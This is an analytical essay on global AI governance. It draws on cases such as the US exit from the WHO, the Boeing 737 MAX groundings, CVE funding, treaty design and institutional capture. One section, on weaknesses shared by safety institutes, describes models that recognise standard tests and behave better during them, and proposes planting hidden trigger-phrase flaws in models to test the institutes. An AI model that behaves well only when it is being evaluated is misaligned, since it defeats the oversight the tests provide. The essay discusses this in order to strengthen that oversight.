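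On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The United States had been the largest contributor, giving about $1.3 billion over 2022 and 2023. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, to $4.2 billion, and expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by mid-2026. Other governments agreed to raise their membership fees by 20%, and China pledged $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year, compared with roughly $650 million a year from the United States.

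The WHO's ability to make decisions survived better than its ability to carry out its work. Its members adopted the Pandemic Agreement four months after the American announcement. But in March 2025 the organisation's head warned that a network of more than 700 laboratories that track measles and rubella faced imminent shutdown, because the United States was its only funder. The network looks highly dispersed, since its laboratories are spread across the world and many belong to national governments. It still had a single point of failure, because losing its one donor could stop the whole network.

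Losing a powerful member doesn't usually kill an organisation. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly* finds that the risk of death rises with the share of members that leave, but that the exit of a region's dominant state is associated with survival. Many such states later return, often after reforms. In January 2021, President Biden cancelled Trump's first withdrawal of the United States from the WHO. The association with survival may partly be because strong organisations are the ones that can survive such a loss, and a regional body losing a regional power differs from an organisation losing the world's largest donor.

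An AI authority would be more exposed to an American withdrawal than the WHO is. Other donors can replace at least some of the lost money, but they couldn't replace access to American laboratories. A diversified budget, or an endowment paid in advance, would protect little beyond the staff's salaries.

### Two days in March 2019

Many independent national authorities regulate aviation, and the Boeing 737 MAX case shows them failing together and also correcting one another. A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, software called MCAS relied on a faulty reading from one sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

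China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash. Britain, the EU and others followed on 12 March, the same day the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had approved the aircraft, said its review had found no basis for grounding it. The FAA reversed its position on 13 March, after satellite data showed similarities between the two flights. By then about 50 countries had acted.

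Of the four cases, this one best supports polycentric governance. If the FAA had been a world regulator with sole power to ground aircraft, the MAX would have kept flying everywhere for two more days, and perhaps longer, since the foreign groundings added to the pressure on the US government. Any country could keep the aircraft out of its own airspace without American consent. The decisions weren't fully independent, because many governments acted after seeing others do so, but they didn't need to be, since copying a correct decision saves time.

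The same authorities had missed the danger when they first approved the aircraft. The FAA didn't fully understand how much power Boeing had given MCAS, partly because Boeing had not explained it adequately and Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the agency. Other regulators then accepted the American approval with limited checks of their own, which meant that much of their knowledge of the MAX also came from Boeing. None of the authorities ordered a general grounding after the first crash, although an internal FAA analysis in late 2018 estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix.

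Under mutual recognition, regulators accept one another's approvals, so one regulator's mistake can get past all of them. The European regulator responded to this problem by running its own review of the Boeing 737 MAX before letting it fly again in January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA had done so. Chinese airlines didn't resume flying it until January 2023, a delay that some observers attributed partly to trade tensions with the United States. A regulator can use an independent veto for political purposes as well as for safety, and outsiders often can't tell which purpose it has in mind.

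A national veto of this kind could work on AI services that a company runs, but it would come too late for a model whose weights are already public.

### One catalogue for every software flaw

Since 1999, a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) has given each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that a bank, a software company and a government agency can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. More than 450 companies and other organisations in about 40 countries can assign these numbers, and thousands of security products use them.

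The catalogue depended on a contract between the US government and MITRE, an American non-profit. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the catalogue's board that the contract would run out the next day. The government extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment, so the service continued without a break.

The effects of a break would have been gradual at first, because the old records were public and many organisations held blocks of unused numbers that they could keep assigning. VulnCheck, a security company, reserved 1,000 numbers to help cover a gap. But nobody would have had clear authority to hand out new blocks or settle disputes, and two organisations could have started giving the same flaw different numbers.

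Alternatives appeared quickly. Members of the catalogue's board announced a foundation to take it over, a Luxembourg security centre proposed a decentralised numbering system, and the EU opened its own database to the public in May. Several databases protect the records, but several numbering systems would defeat the purpose of the catalogue. The safer arrangement is a single, central set of numbers with several funders and several organisations able to run it.

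AI governance will need shared reference points, such as a register of chips or a common way to identify a model and its modified copies. If governments build one, they should decide who pays for it and who can take it over before hundreds of organisations depend on it.

### What could defeat many AI bodies at once

Counting the AI governance bodies overstates how much backup exists, because they share some of the weaknesses seen in the four cases.

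Shared tests are the most obvious way for several safety institutes to fail at once. A model that recognises a standard test and behaves better during it can mislead every institute that uses the test. Public test questions can also end up in training data, which makes a model look more capable than it is. The institutes could limit both problems by agreeing on how to run and report evaluations while each keeps some questions and methods private. Their results would then be somewhat harder to compare, and mutual recognition would take longer.

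Overlapping expertise is another shared weakness, since Bengio leads or co-leads the two main scientific reports. Both draw on many other experts, so he can't decide their conclusions alone. Still, a government should not treat agreement between the reports as fully independent confirmation, because a mistaken assumption common among leading researchers could appear in both.

Dependence on developers is probably the most serious problem, and it closely resembles the Boeing 737 MAX case. If a company omits an important result from the data it shares, by accident or on purpose, every institute that relies on that data may make the same mistake.

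Suppose that five institutes each miss 20% of dangers, and that half of those misses occur because the developer didn't disclose something to any of them. The chance that every institute misses a danger is then about 10%, whether there are five institutes or fifty. A single inspectorate that had a legal right to examine the model and missed only 8% would do better than all fifty. This is an argument for a strong central inspector, though a national institute with the same right would provide the same benefit, and two such institutes with different methods would do better still.

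Political dependence can have the same effect. If the secret American framework for new models does stop companies from sharing them with foreign testers, one decision in Washington could leave several institutes without access on the same day.

Governments could measure how independent their institutes are from one another. A developer could prepare several models with known hidden flaws, such as a willingness to help with a cyberattack after a particular phrase, and give them to each institute without disclosing the flaws. If different institutes missed different flaws, together they would catch most of them. If they all missed the same ones, another institute using the same methods would add very little, and the money would be better spent on new tests or fuller access.

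## Who joins, how strict the rules are, and the choice of forum

An inspectorate can examine models only in countries that let it in, and countries are more willing to join an agreement that demands little of them. Negotiators can therefore often gain breadth (more members) by giving up depth (stricter rules), or the reverse.

### Easy promises get kept

States keep most of their treaty promises, and in the early 1990s some scholars concluded from this that treaties need advice and openness more than penalties. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, replied that high compliance may only show that the treaties required little. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it changes what states would have done without it. By that measure, a ban on something no state planned to do has no depth, even if every state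 obeys it.

Downs and his colleagues also argued that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, because the more a government gives up by complying, the more it gains by cheating. In the two-government race, where cheating gained 1, the expected penalty had to be at least 1. If a government gives up only 0.1 by complying, a penalty of 0.2 with a 50% chance of detection is enough. Perfect compliance with a vague AI declaration is therefore almost no evidence that the same governments would obey a limit on training.

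A strict agreement that leaves out some developers can reduce risk more than a mild one that covers them all, even when a single developer could cause a disaster. Suppose that ten developers each have a 2% chance per year of publishing a dangerous model. The chance that at least one does is about 18% per year. A mild agreement that covers all ten and halves each one's risk lowers this to about 10%. A strict agreement that covers only nine, but cuts their risk to 0.2% each, lowers it to about 4%.

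That advantage disappears if developers can move. If four of the nine relocate to the country outside the strict agreement and go back to a 2% risk, the total risk rises to between 10% and 11%, slightly worse than under the mild agreement. A narrow agreement therefore needs to make staying outside unattractive. The Montreal Protocol did this by restricting its members' trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with non-members, and eventually every UN member joined. Restricting chip sales to non-members could do the same for AI, because a country that can't buy chips is a poor place for developers to move to.

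### What Kyoto and Paris each gave up

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol gave binding targets to industrialised countries, which were to cut their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels on average between 2008 and 2012. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets. A few months earlier, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that left developing countries without targets, and no president submitted the protocol to the Senate. Canada ratified it, but its emissions rose far above its target, and it withdrew in 2012.

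All the countries that kept their targets through 2012 complied, some of them by buying credits from abroad. This is close to what Downs and his colleagues would have predicted. The two countries with the hardest cuts to make were outside the protocol, and much of the total reduction came from the collapse of heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc in the early 1990s, before negotiations on the protocol began. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels grew by about half between 1990 and 2012.

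Nearly every state joined the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which each government sets its own target and submits a new one every five years. Governments must report on their progress but have no legal duty to reach their targets. In the last hours of the talks, American lawyers insisted on changing one "shall" to "should" in the sentence on rich countries' targets, so that President Obama could join without the Senate's approval.

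The concession led the United States to join, but it left in November 2020, returned in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. That same month, President Trump also ordered US withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention that underlies both agreements.

The Paris Agreement stayed in force after the United States first withdrew, and no other country followed. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming, down from the 3 to 3.5°C projected when governments adopted the agreement. The agreement accounts for only part of that improvement, because cheap solar power also contributed.

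Loose climate pledges survive a country's departure partly because the remaining countries still benefit from their own solar farms. A limit on AI training would be more fragile. If the United States left, China would have a strong reason to leave immediately, and vice versa.

### Which states each AI rule needs

The number of members that an AI agreement needs depends on the rule.

| Rule | States that have to take part | Main gap if others stay out |
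|---|---|---|
| Tests before a frontier model's release | Those with frontier developers, mainly the United States and China | Small, until another country catches up |
| Limit on the computing power used in training | Every state with enough chips to exceed the limit | Developers can train there |
| Control of chip sales | Those that make advanced chips or the machines for making them | Small, until others build their own supply chain |
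| Ban on publishing dangerous weights | Every state where someone has a copy | One release defeats the ban |
| Warnings about serious incidents | Any two or more | Outsiders neither send nor receive warnings |

A strict limit on training needs far more member countries than a loose one. An H100 chip running at half its top speed performs about 4 × 10^21 operations in three months. A developer would need about 26,000 such chips to reach 10^26 operations in that time, and few countries have that many in one place. Reaching 10^24 operations, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, would take only about 260 chips. The number of members needed also grows as algorithms improve.

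Controlling chip sales requires the fewest members, but one of them is Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Taiwan is not a UN member, and most governments do not recognise it as a state. A UN treaty would probably have to reach its factories through an informal arrangement, or through the American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers they depend on.

### What Washington and Beijing have joined

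The United States accepts shallow agreements on AI and resists deeper or more centralised ones. It signed the Bletchley Park declaration in 2023, as did China. In February 2025 it and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, which China and about 60 others supported. A year later it voted against the appointment of the UN scientific panel's members, but in the same month it endorsed the New Delhi summit's voluntary declaration, along with China and more than 80 other countries. China takes part in the UN processes and founded WAICO, the Shanghai organisation, but it is outside the G7, the OECD and the network of AI safety institutes.

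Direct talks between the United States and China have been intermittent. According to Fudan University, they agreed in November 2023 to start talks and held the first round in Geneva in May 2024. Two years later, after Trump visited China, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on talks between their governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Officials met in September, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as calling the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

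At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi set up a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the American text replaces "AI" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

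The next round was due in November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders the same day that the United States would not allow regulation that stifled the technology. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) says he opposed "robust regulation", while Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde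 yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) says he opposed "globalist" regulation. The second wording would leave more room for a deal between two governments.

The main result Washington announced concerned weapons. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major operation should start without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

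Such a promise is worth having, and it goes further than the one Presidents Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither government had announced any plan to let AI start a war, so keeping the promise may not require them to change their behaviour. There is also no public way to verify it. Its depth, in Downs's sense, is probably close to zero for now, though that could change if faster weapons make human approval a military disadvantage.

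Bessent is a finance minister, and the September round took place alongside tariff talks. This choice of forum makes it easier to trade concessions across subjects, such as access to chips in return for inspections, but it also means that a trade dispute could interrupt the AI safety talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries, but the leaders still met. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

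### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain wants a wider agreement through the G20, a group of 19 large economies plus the European Union and the African Union. According to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham first presented the country as an honest broker in September. On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact and promised to put it at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the group in 2027.

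*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

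The third guardrail could be strict, because it would require companies to give outsiders access that they now grant voluntarily. How strict it is will depend on who chooses the experts and what those experts may see. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit, which should give a better idea of how much Britain will ask for.

The G20 is a reasonable size for this. It includes the United States, China, Japan and South Korea, and the Netherlands is represented through the EU. But it has no permanent staff or power to make law, and it normally works by consensus. Given Trump's remarks in Shenzhen, he would probably accept only a mild text. Britain could go ahead without him, as the other leaders did in November 2025 when they adopted a declaration in Johannesburg while the United States boycotted the meeting. But a compact on frontier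 AI without the United States would leave out most of the developers it is meant to cover.

### Leaving one forum for another

A government can shop for a forum in several ways:

- It can choose among existing bodies, as a litigant picks the court where the case looks strongest.
- It can move a negotiation from one body to another, which the legal scholar Laurence Helfer calls regime shifting.
- It can leave, or threaten to leave, in order to escape a rule or force a change.
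- It can create a new body with different members or voting rules.

Patents are the classic case of regime shifting. In the 1970s developing countries wanted cheaper access to foreign technology, so they negotiated a code of conduct on technology transfer at UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, and tried to loosen the main patent treaty at WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property. They were the majority in both bodies, but rich countries resisted and both efforts had stalled by the mid-1980s. About 50 countries still refused to grant patents on medicines.

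American drug, software and entertainment companies wanted stronger protection for their intellectual property, and WIPO had no effective way to punish a country that copied their products. They persuaded their government to move intellectual property into the Uruguay Round of trade talks, where the United States could offer access to its market in return. India and Brazil objected. In 1988 the United States put 100% tariffs on some Brazilian goods because Brazil did not protect medicine patents. The final package, which governments signed in 1994, obliged WTO members to grant 20-year patents in nearly all fields, including medicines, and allowed trade sanctions against those that didn't. Poorer countries got extra time to comply.

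Moving the talks succeeded in making the rules broader and deeper, but whether it made them better depends on whom one asks. Drug companies could expect higher returns on their research, while patients in poor countries faced higher prices for medicines. Developing countries and health campaigners later used the World Health Organization and human rights bodies to challenge the rules, and in 2001 WTO members affirmed that governments could override patents to protect public health.

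The landmine ban followed a deadlock in the 1995–96 review of the UN convention on inhumane weapons. Any participant could block a decision, and governments agreed to restrict anti-personnel mines but not to ban them. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban. The final talks, in Oslo, allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, failed to get it and stayed out. In December 1997, 122 states signed the ban.

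More than 160 states eventually joined the treaty, and they have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Russia, China and India never joined. Between December 2025 and February 2026 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left, citing the threat from Russia, which borders each of them. A strict agreement can do much good without the great powers, but their absence can eventually lead members that feel threatened to leave.

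The founders of the landmine treaty bound only themselves, while the United States used its market to bind countries that had said no. This distinguishes the two cases better than motives do, since both groups believed they were improving the rules. For frontier AI, the landmine route is the weaker precedent. A mine that Canada destroys can't injure anyone, whatever Russia does, but a ban on dangerous models would achieve little if the United States and China stayed outside.

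### Is the Shanghai organisation a rival?

In *Contested Multilateralism*, Julia Morse and Robert Keohane (2014) describe how dissatisfied states, sometimes with companies or campaigners, use one international institution to challenge another. This requires an existing institution with established rules, a dissatisfied coalition that turns to an alternative, and rules in the alternative that conflict with the old ones or significantly change them. When the coalition sets up a new institution for this purpose, Morse and Keohane call it competitive regime creation.

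The renewable energy agency IRENA is one of their examples. Germany led its creation in 2009 because IRENA's supporters thought the International Energy Agency favoured fossil fuels and nuclear power. Any UN member can join IRENA, while the older agency admits only OECD members. The parallel with WAICO is close, and Guey and colleagues also classify WAICO as competitive regime creation. In their reading, WAICO accepts thin common values in order to have a broad membership, whereas the Western-led bodies stay smaller for the sake of cohesion.

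WAICO clearly meets the second condition. China and many developing countries have no vote in the OECD or the G7, but they now have one in WAICO. It meets the first condition only partly, because AI has no dominant institution with firm rules to challenge. It doesn't yet meet the third, since it has issued no rules and its founding agreement aims at convergence with the UN process.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency with universal membership, already works on the digital divide, so one could object that China didn't need a new body. Guey and colleagues answer that the ITU is a technical agency, not a general forum for AI rules. That supports their reading, since states are more likely to create a body when no existing one suits them, but it could equally mean that WAICO fills a gap. For now, WAICO is a potential competitor. It would become an actual one if it adopted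 a testing standard that contradicted the work of the OECD or the safety institutes and its members told companies to use that standard instead.

Even then, the institutions can cooperate. The International Energy Agency signed a cooperation agreement with IRENA in 2012, three years after the newer agency was founded, and now publishes a great deal on renewable energy.

### When rivalry raises standards

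Competition between forums tends to lower standards when the regulated party picks the forum and someone else bears the risk. In shipping, for example, an owner can register a vessel in almost any country, and for decades many chose countries with low taxes and lax inspections. As a remedy, European port authorities agreed in 1982 to inspect foreign ships and share the results. They now rank countries' registries by their safety records, inspect ships from the worst ones more often and can ban repeat offenders. Ships from a bad registry therefore face delays and extra expense. Liberia, once known for lax registration, is now on the European authorities' list of good performers.

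The remedy works because a ship has to enter a port. AI services are similar because a company needs permission, or at least tolerance, to sell in a large market. A government could accept tests from any recognised institute and check how strict each institute is, which would let institutes compete on quality. Published model weights don't have to pass through a comparable checkpoint, so competition between forums is much more likely to lower standards for them.

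Some writers would stop trying to bring the forums together. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that waiting for global rules is futile, and that the important decisions will come in the places where people use AI, such as banks, laboratories and city governments. The argument is strong for those uses, because a hospital in Brazil and a bank in Germany have different risks and laws, and can learn from each other's mistakes without a common regulator. But the article excludes infrastructure such as chips and data centres, so it offers little support for accepting fragmented rules on frontier training.

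It also predicts that "the companies that learn to navigate it will shape AI's future". Critics of fragmentation would agree, but they see this as the problem. Unlike a start-up in Nairobi, a large developer can hire lawyers in 40 countries, launch first where the rules suit it and threaten to withhold products elsewhere.

Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs (2007) made the same point about states in *The Empire's New Clothes*. They argued that powerful countries prefer many narrow agreements and move to a new venue when weaker countries gain influence in the old one. Separate venues also make it harder for weaker countries to form alliances across subjects, and attending all the meetings is costly.

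The patent story supports their argument but complicates the usual conclusion that weaker states should want a central institution. Developing countries lost ground when the subject moved from two forums where they had the votes to a third, which became the strongest and most centralised of the three. They lost because the other side had a large market and could choose the forum. An AI authority would protect them only if its strongest members couldn't take the important subjects elsewhere.

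## Who controls the institutions

A strong country that dislikes an institution can turn to another one, but it may do better to stay and steer the institution from inside. Companies can try this too. An institution is captured when it is steered by those it is meant to oversee or by one powerful member. Critics of a central AI body fear that it would be easy to capture and dangerous afterwards, while critics of a polycentric system fear that whoever can afford to attend every meeting will control it.

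### One body to lobby, or ten

The case against a central body rests on three premises. The body's decisions apply to everyone, so influencing it is worth more than influencing any one national regulator. Lobbying one body costs less than lobbying many. And if the body goes wrong, nobody else has the authority to correct it. Cihon and colleagues accept the point about cost, but add that with many parallel institutions, only powerful actors can send representatives to every forum.

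Centralisation makes lobbying cheaper for everyone, but it helps poorly funded groups more, because they cannot afford to attend many institutions. Suppose a company has $20 million a year for lobbying, a campaign group has $400,000, and a serious presence at one institution costs at least $200,000. If there is only one institution, both attend, and the company outspends the group 50 to 1. If there are ten, the company can spend $2 million at each, while the group can afford only two and leaves the company unopposed at the other eight. How much the group gains from centralisation depends on whether an outnumbered critic can change anything by attending.

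National governments can correct for a captured central body unless its rules override stricter national ones. When the American aviation regulator was slow to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, other countries could ground it themselves. A captured AI agency would likewise do much less damage if its standards were a minimum that any government could exceed. Having many regulators does not always make capture harder, however, because a company that wants to publish a dangerous model's weights needs only one lenient government.

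### The WHO and the 2009 influenza pandemic

Cihon and colleagues cite the World Health Organization's handling of H1N1 influenza as an example of undue corporate influence on a central body. The WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June 2009. Several governments had signed contracts with vaccine makers that took effect on such a declaration, so this one decision triggered large vaccine orders in many countries. The disease was milder than many people had feared, and governments were left with millions of unused doses.

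A year later Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter published an investigation in the BMJ, a British medical journal. They found that scientists who helped write the WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic drugs and vaccines had done paid work for companies that made them, and that the WHO had not published these interests. The WHO had also kept secret the names of nearly all members of the emergency committee that advised on the declaration, saying this protected them from outside pressure.

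Two official inquiries followed. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments, concluded in June 2010 that the response had wasted large sums of public money and caused unjustified fear. It criticised the WHO's secrecy and said that questions about drug companies' possible influence needed proper answers. But it also blamed national and EU health authorities.

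The other inquiry, by a committee of outside experts under the American physician Harvey Fineberg, reported in May 2011. It found no evidence of malfeasance and no direct evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions. But it faulted the WHO for keeping the names of its emergency committee's members secret and for lacking adequate procedures to disclose and manage conflicts of interest. Although these criticisms were serious, the findings call for some caution because the WHO's director-general had appointed the Fineberg committee.

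The case shows how a central body can lose trust even when there is no proof of capture. Nobody outside the WHO could check its advisers' interests at the time, so it had no good answer to the accusations. This problem would be harder for an AI agency, because many of the people who understand frontier models work, or recently worked, for the companies that build them.

### Counting industry influence on AI rules

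*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic recent attempt to describe how AI companies influence regulation. It lists 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. The mechanisms include lobbying, political donations and "revolving doors", where people move between government and industry jobs.

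They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from articles they had already collected. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around the time of three AI summits and the final talks on the EU's AI Act. Two people labelled each article separately and then settled their differences by discussion.

The study found 249 instances, 79 in the first group and 170 in the second. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none. The most common justification, in 16% of articles, was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15%. All ten revolving-door cases were national: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France.

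The study by Birhane and colleagues is better as a catalogue of capture methods than as an estimate of their success. They state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their list also goes well beyond steering a regulator and includes exaggerated product claims, event sponsorship and breaches of copyright law. The choice of articles made a large difference too, with lobbying appearing in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the Reuters articles. Before discussion, the two labellers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35.

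The most relevant evidence on the choice between one body and many comes from the EU, which makes AI rules for 27 countries. Birhane and colleagues cite findings that its technology laws are the biggest target of corporate lobbying. They also report that its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies helped to draft, grew weaker at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. These findings fit the prediction that a central rule-maker attracts lobbyists. Yet the EU still has stricter AI law than the United States, where companies can lobby in Washington and fifty state capitals, so the body that attracts the most lobbying does not necessarily give way to it most.

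### Who can afford to be everywhere

Environmental researchers have studied polycentric systems that look open to all but aren't. Tiffany Morrison, Neil Adger and colleagues argue in *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* (2019) that studies of polycentric systems tend to map the institutions and neglect the power inside them. They distinguish three kinds of power. Power by design comes from formal authority, such as a law or a budget. Pragmatic power belongs to the people who apply the rules and can interpret, delay or ignore them. Framing power belongs to whoever defines the problem and so decides which solutions seem reasonable.

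An organisation chart shows only power by design. In an earlier study of Australia's Great Barrier Reef, Morrison found that a dense polycentric system had developed between 1975 and 2011. From 2005 onwards, she identified at least ten types of change that weakened the system or threatened to redirect it, although its structure remained dense and stable. Inventories of AI institutions could miss similar changes. If a developer decides which test results to share with several safety institutes, it has pragmatic power over all of them without a seat on any. But Morrison and colleagues did not show that hidden power is worse in polycentric systems than in central ones, and the people who apply a world agency's rules would have pragmatic power too.

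Little systematic evidence exists on how much it costs a government to attend many AI forums. As a rough illustration, sending two officials to two meetings a year at each of eight bodies, at $5,000 per person per trip, would cost $160,000 a year. Most governments could afford that. It is harder to find people who understand both AI and diplomacy, and to leave them enough time at home to write the country's own rules.

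The UN Advisory Body found that 118 countries took part in none of seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN, and that only the G7 members took part in all seven. The count of 118 is often used to measure the burden of joining many separate initiatives, but it also reflects exclusion, because some of the initiatives, including the G7's own, were open only to members or invited guests. Nearly 170 states came to the first UN Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, compared with 75 that had taken part in at least one of the seven initiatives, so many governments apparently will send someone if there is one open meeting.

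Centralisation reduces the number of places where a small country needs staff, but sending them to even one meeting can be too expensive. In November 2026 Zambia abstained on a UN resolution about AI governance because funding had not been secured for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The resolution that created the Dialogue leaves travel support to voluntary donations. A permanent organisation poses the same problem on a larger scale. Around 2000, more than 20 members of the World Trade Organization had no office in Geneva, where it meets all year round.

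Large companies have less trouble getting access. Common Dreams, citing Axios, reported that the UN's telecommunications agency had scheduled the first meeting of a new AI for Good Global Commission in Geneva for the day after the Dialogue closed. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, co-chairs it with Rwanda's president, and its members include the head of Amazon. The commission isn't a regulator, but it gives executives a regular place near the UN's AI work that most campaign groups don't have.

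In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) is more hopeful about dispersed power. Drawing on 1,041 policy documents from international bodies, he argues that very different forums have arrived at similar priorities, such as accountability and data protection. He adds that hosting discussions itself brings influence. ASEAN, the group of Southeast Asian states, deals separately with the United States, China and India without adopting any of their approaches, and the African Union has demanded a part in designing global rules.

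Small countries can probably achieve more together in a regional body than alone in a global one. Similar priorities in official documents are weaker evidence, because they don't show who chose them. Turbov himself notes that the OECD's principles became the baseline that the G20 endorsed and national strategies cite. Governments may have converged on good ideas, but the same pattern would appear if a club of rich countries had framed the issue for everyone else.

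### Who steers the UN scientific panel

The UN's scientific panel on AI has no power over anyone, so its independence is most of what it has to offer. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives governments a say in who sits on it but no say in what it writes. The selection went as follows:

1. The UN held an open call in September and October 2025 and received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries.
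2. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the telecommunications agency, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.
3. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation and none employed by the UN.
4. The General Assembly voted on the list as a whole on 12 February 2026.

The UN vote on the panel was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. According to AP (2026), the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, complained of the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen it, and refused to cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel has two American and two Chinese members. Ukraine objected to the Russian member because of his links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. Britain voted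 in favour but urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for handling evidence and disagreement (UN, 2026).

Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and more say in nominations, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Governments have much more influence over the climate panel, the IPCC. They help set its questions and approve its summaries line by line, which makes the findings hard for them to disown later but also means that an assessment takes six to seven years. The AI panel reports every year, and its findings need no UN approval,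 according to the UN's *FAQ*.

Governments still have indirect influence. They can reconsider the panel's terms at a review in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, before the members' appointments end in February 2029. Russia's November resolution, on which Zambia abstained, also dealt with support for the panel. It passed in committee by 79 votes to 57, over objections from the United States and the EU. Mexico voted for it while asking others to respect the panel's existing mandate.

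Independence from industry is less secure. Almost everyone in the negotiations wanted it, Oweke writes, yet four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. They include a research director at Google DeepMind and a scientist at Microsoft, according to CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel*. The limit of two members per affiliation doesn't cap the industry's total. But four members can't outvote the other 36, and a panel with nobody from industry would know less about how companies build these systems. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed allowing at most three industry-linked experts in each working group and creating separate advisory councils for companies and civil society.

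The final UN resolution requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, which an earlier draft (2025) only encouraged, but it doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that the panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions, and published no declarations by individual members. They add that this is not evidence of capture. In September Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. Such ties don't prove that anyone changed a finding, but readers can't judge for themselves without published declarations, as was the case with the WHO in 2009.

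Tucker and colleagues want the panel to have a searchable database of each expert's interests, following the European Medicines Agency's approach, and a standing committee that can exclude members from work where they have a conflict. They also want a firewall between the panel's scientific work and its support staff, who sit in the UN's digital technology office, which has its own policy agenda. Governments had tried to avoid giving that office the job, according to Oweke, but its head now coordinates the staff. This criticism comes from a supporter of the panel, since Dignum sat on the Advisory Body that recommended creating it.

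Even with all these reforms, the panel would still depend on developers for much of its evidence, a subtler form of dependence that only independent testing would change. The panel warns that developers test their own models, but its report relies heavily on results that developers or people close to them produced.

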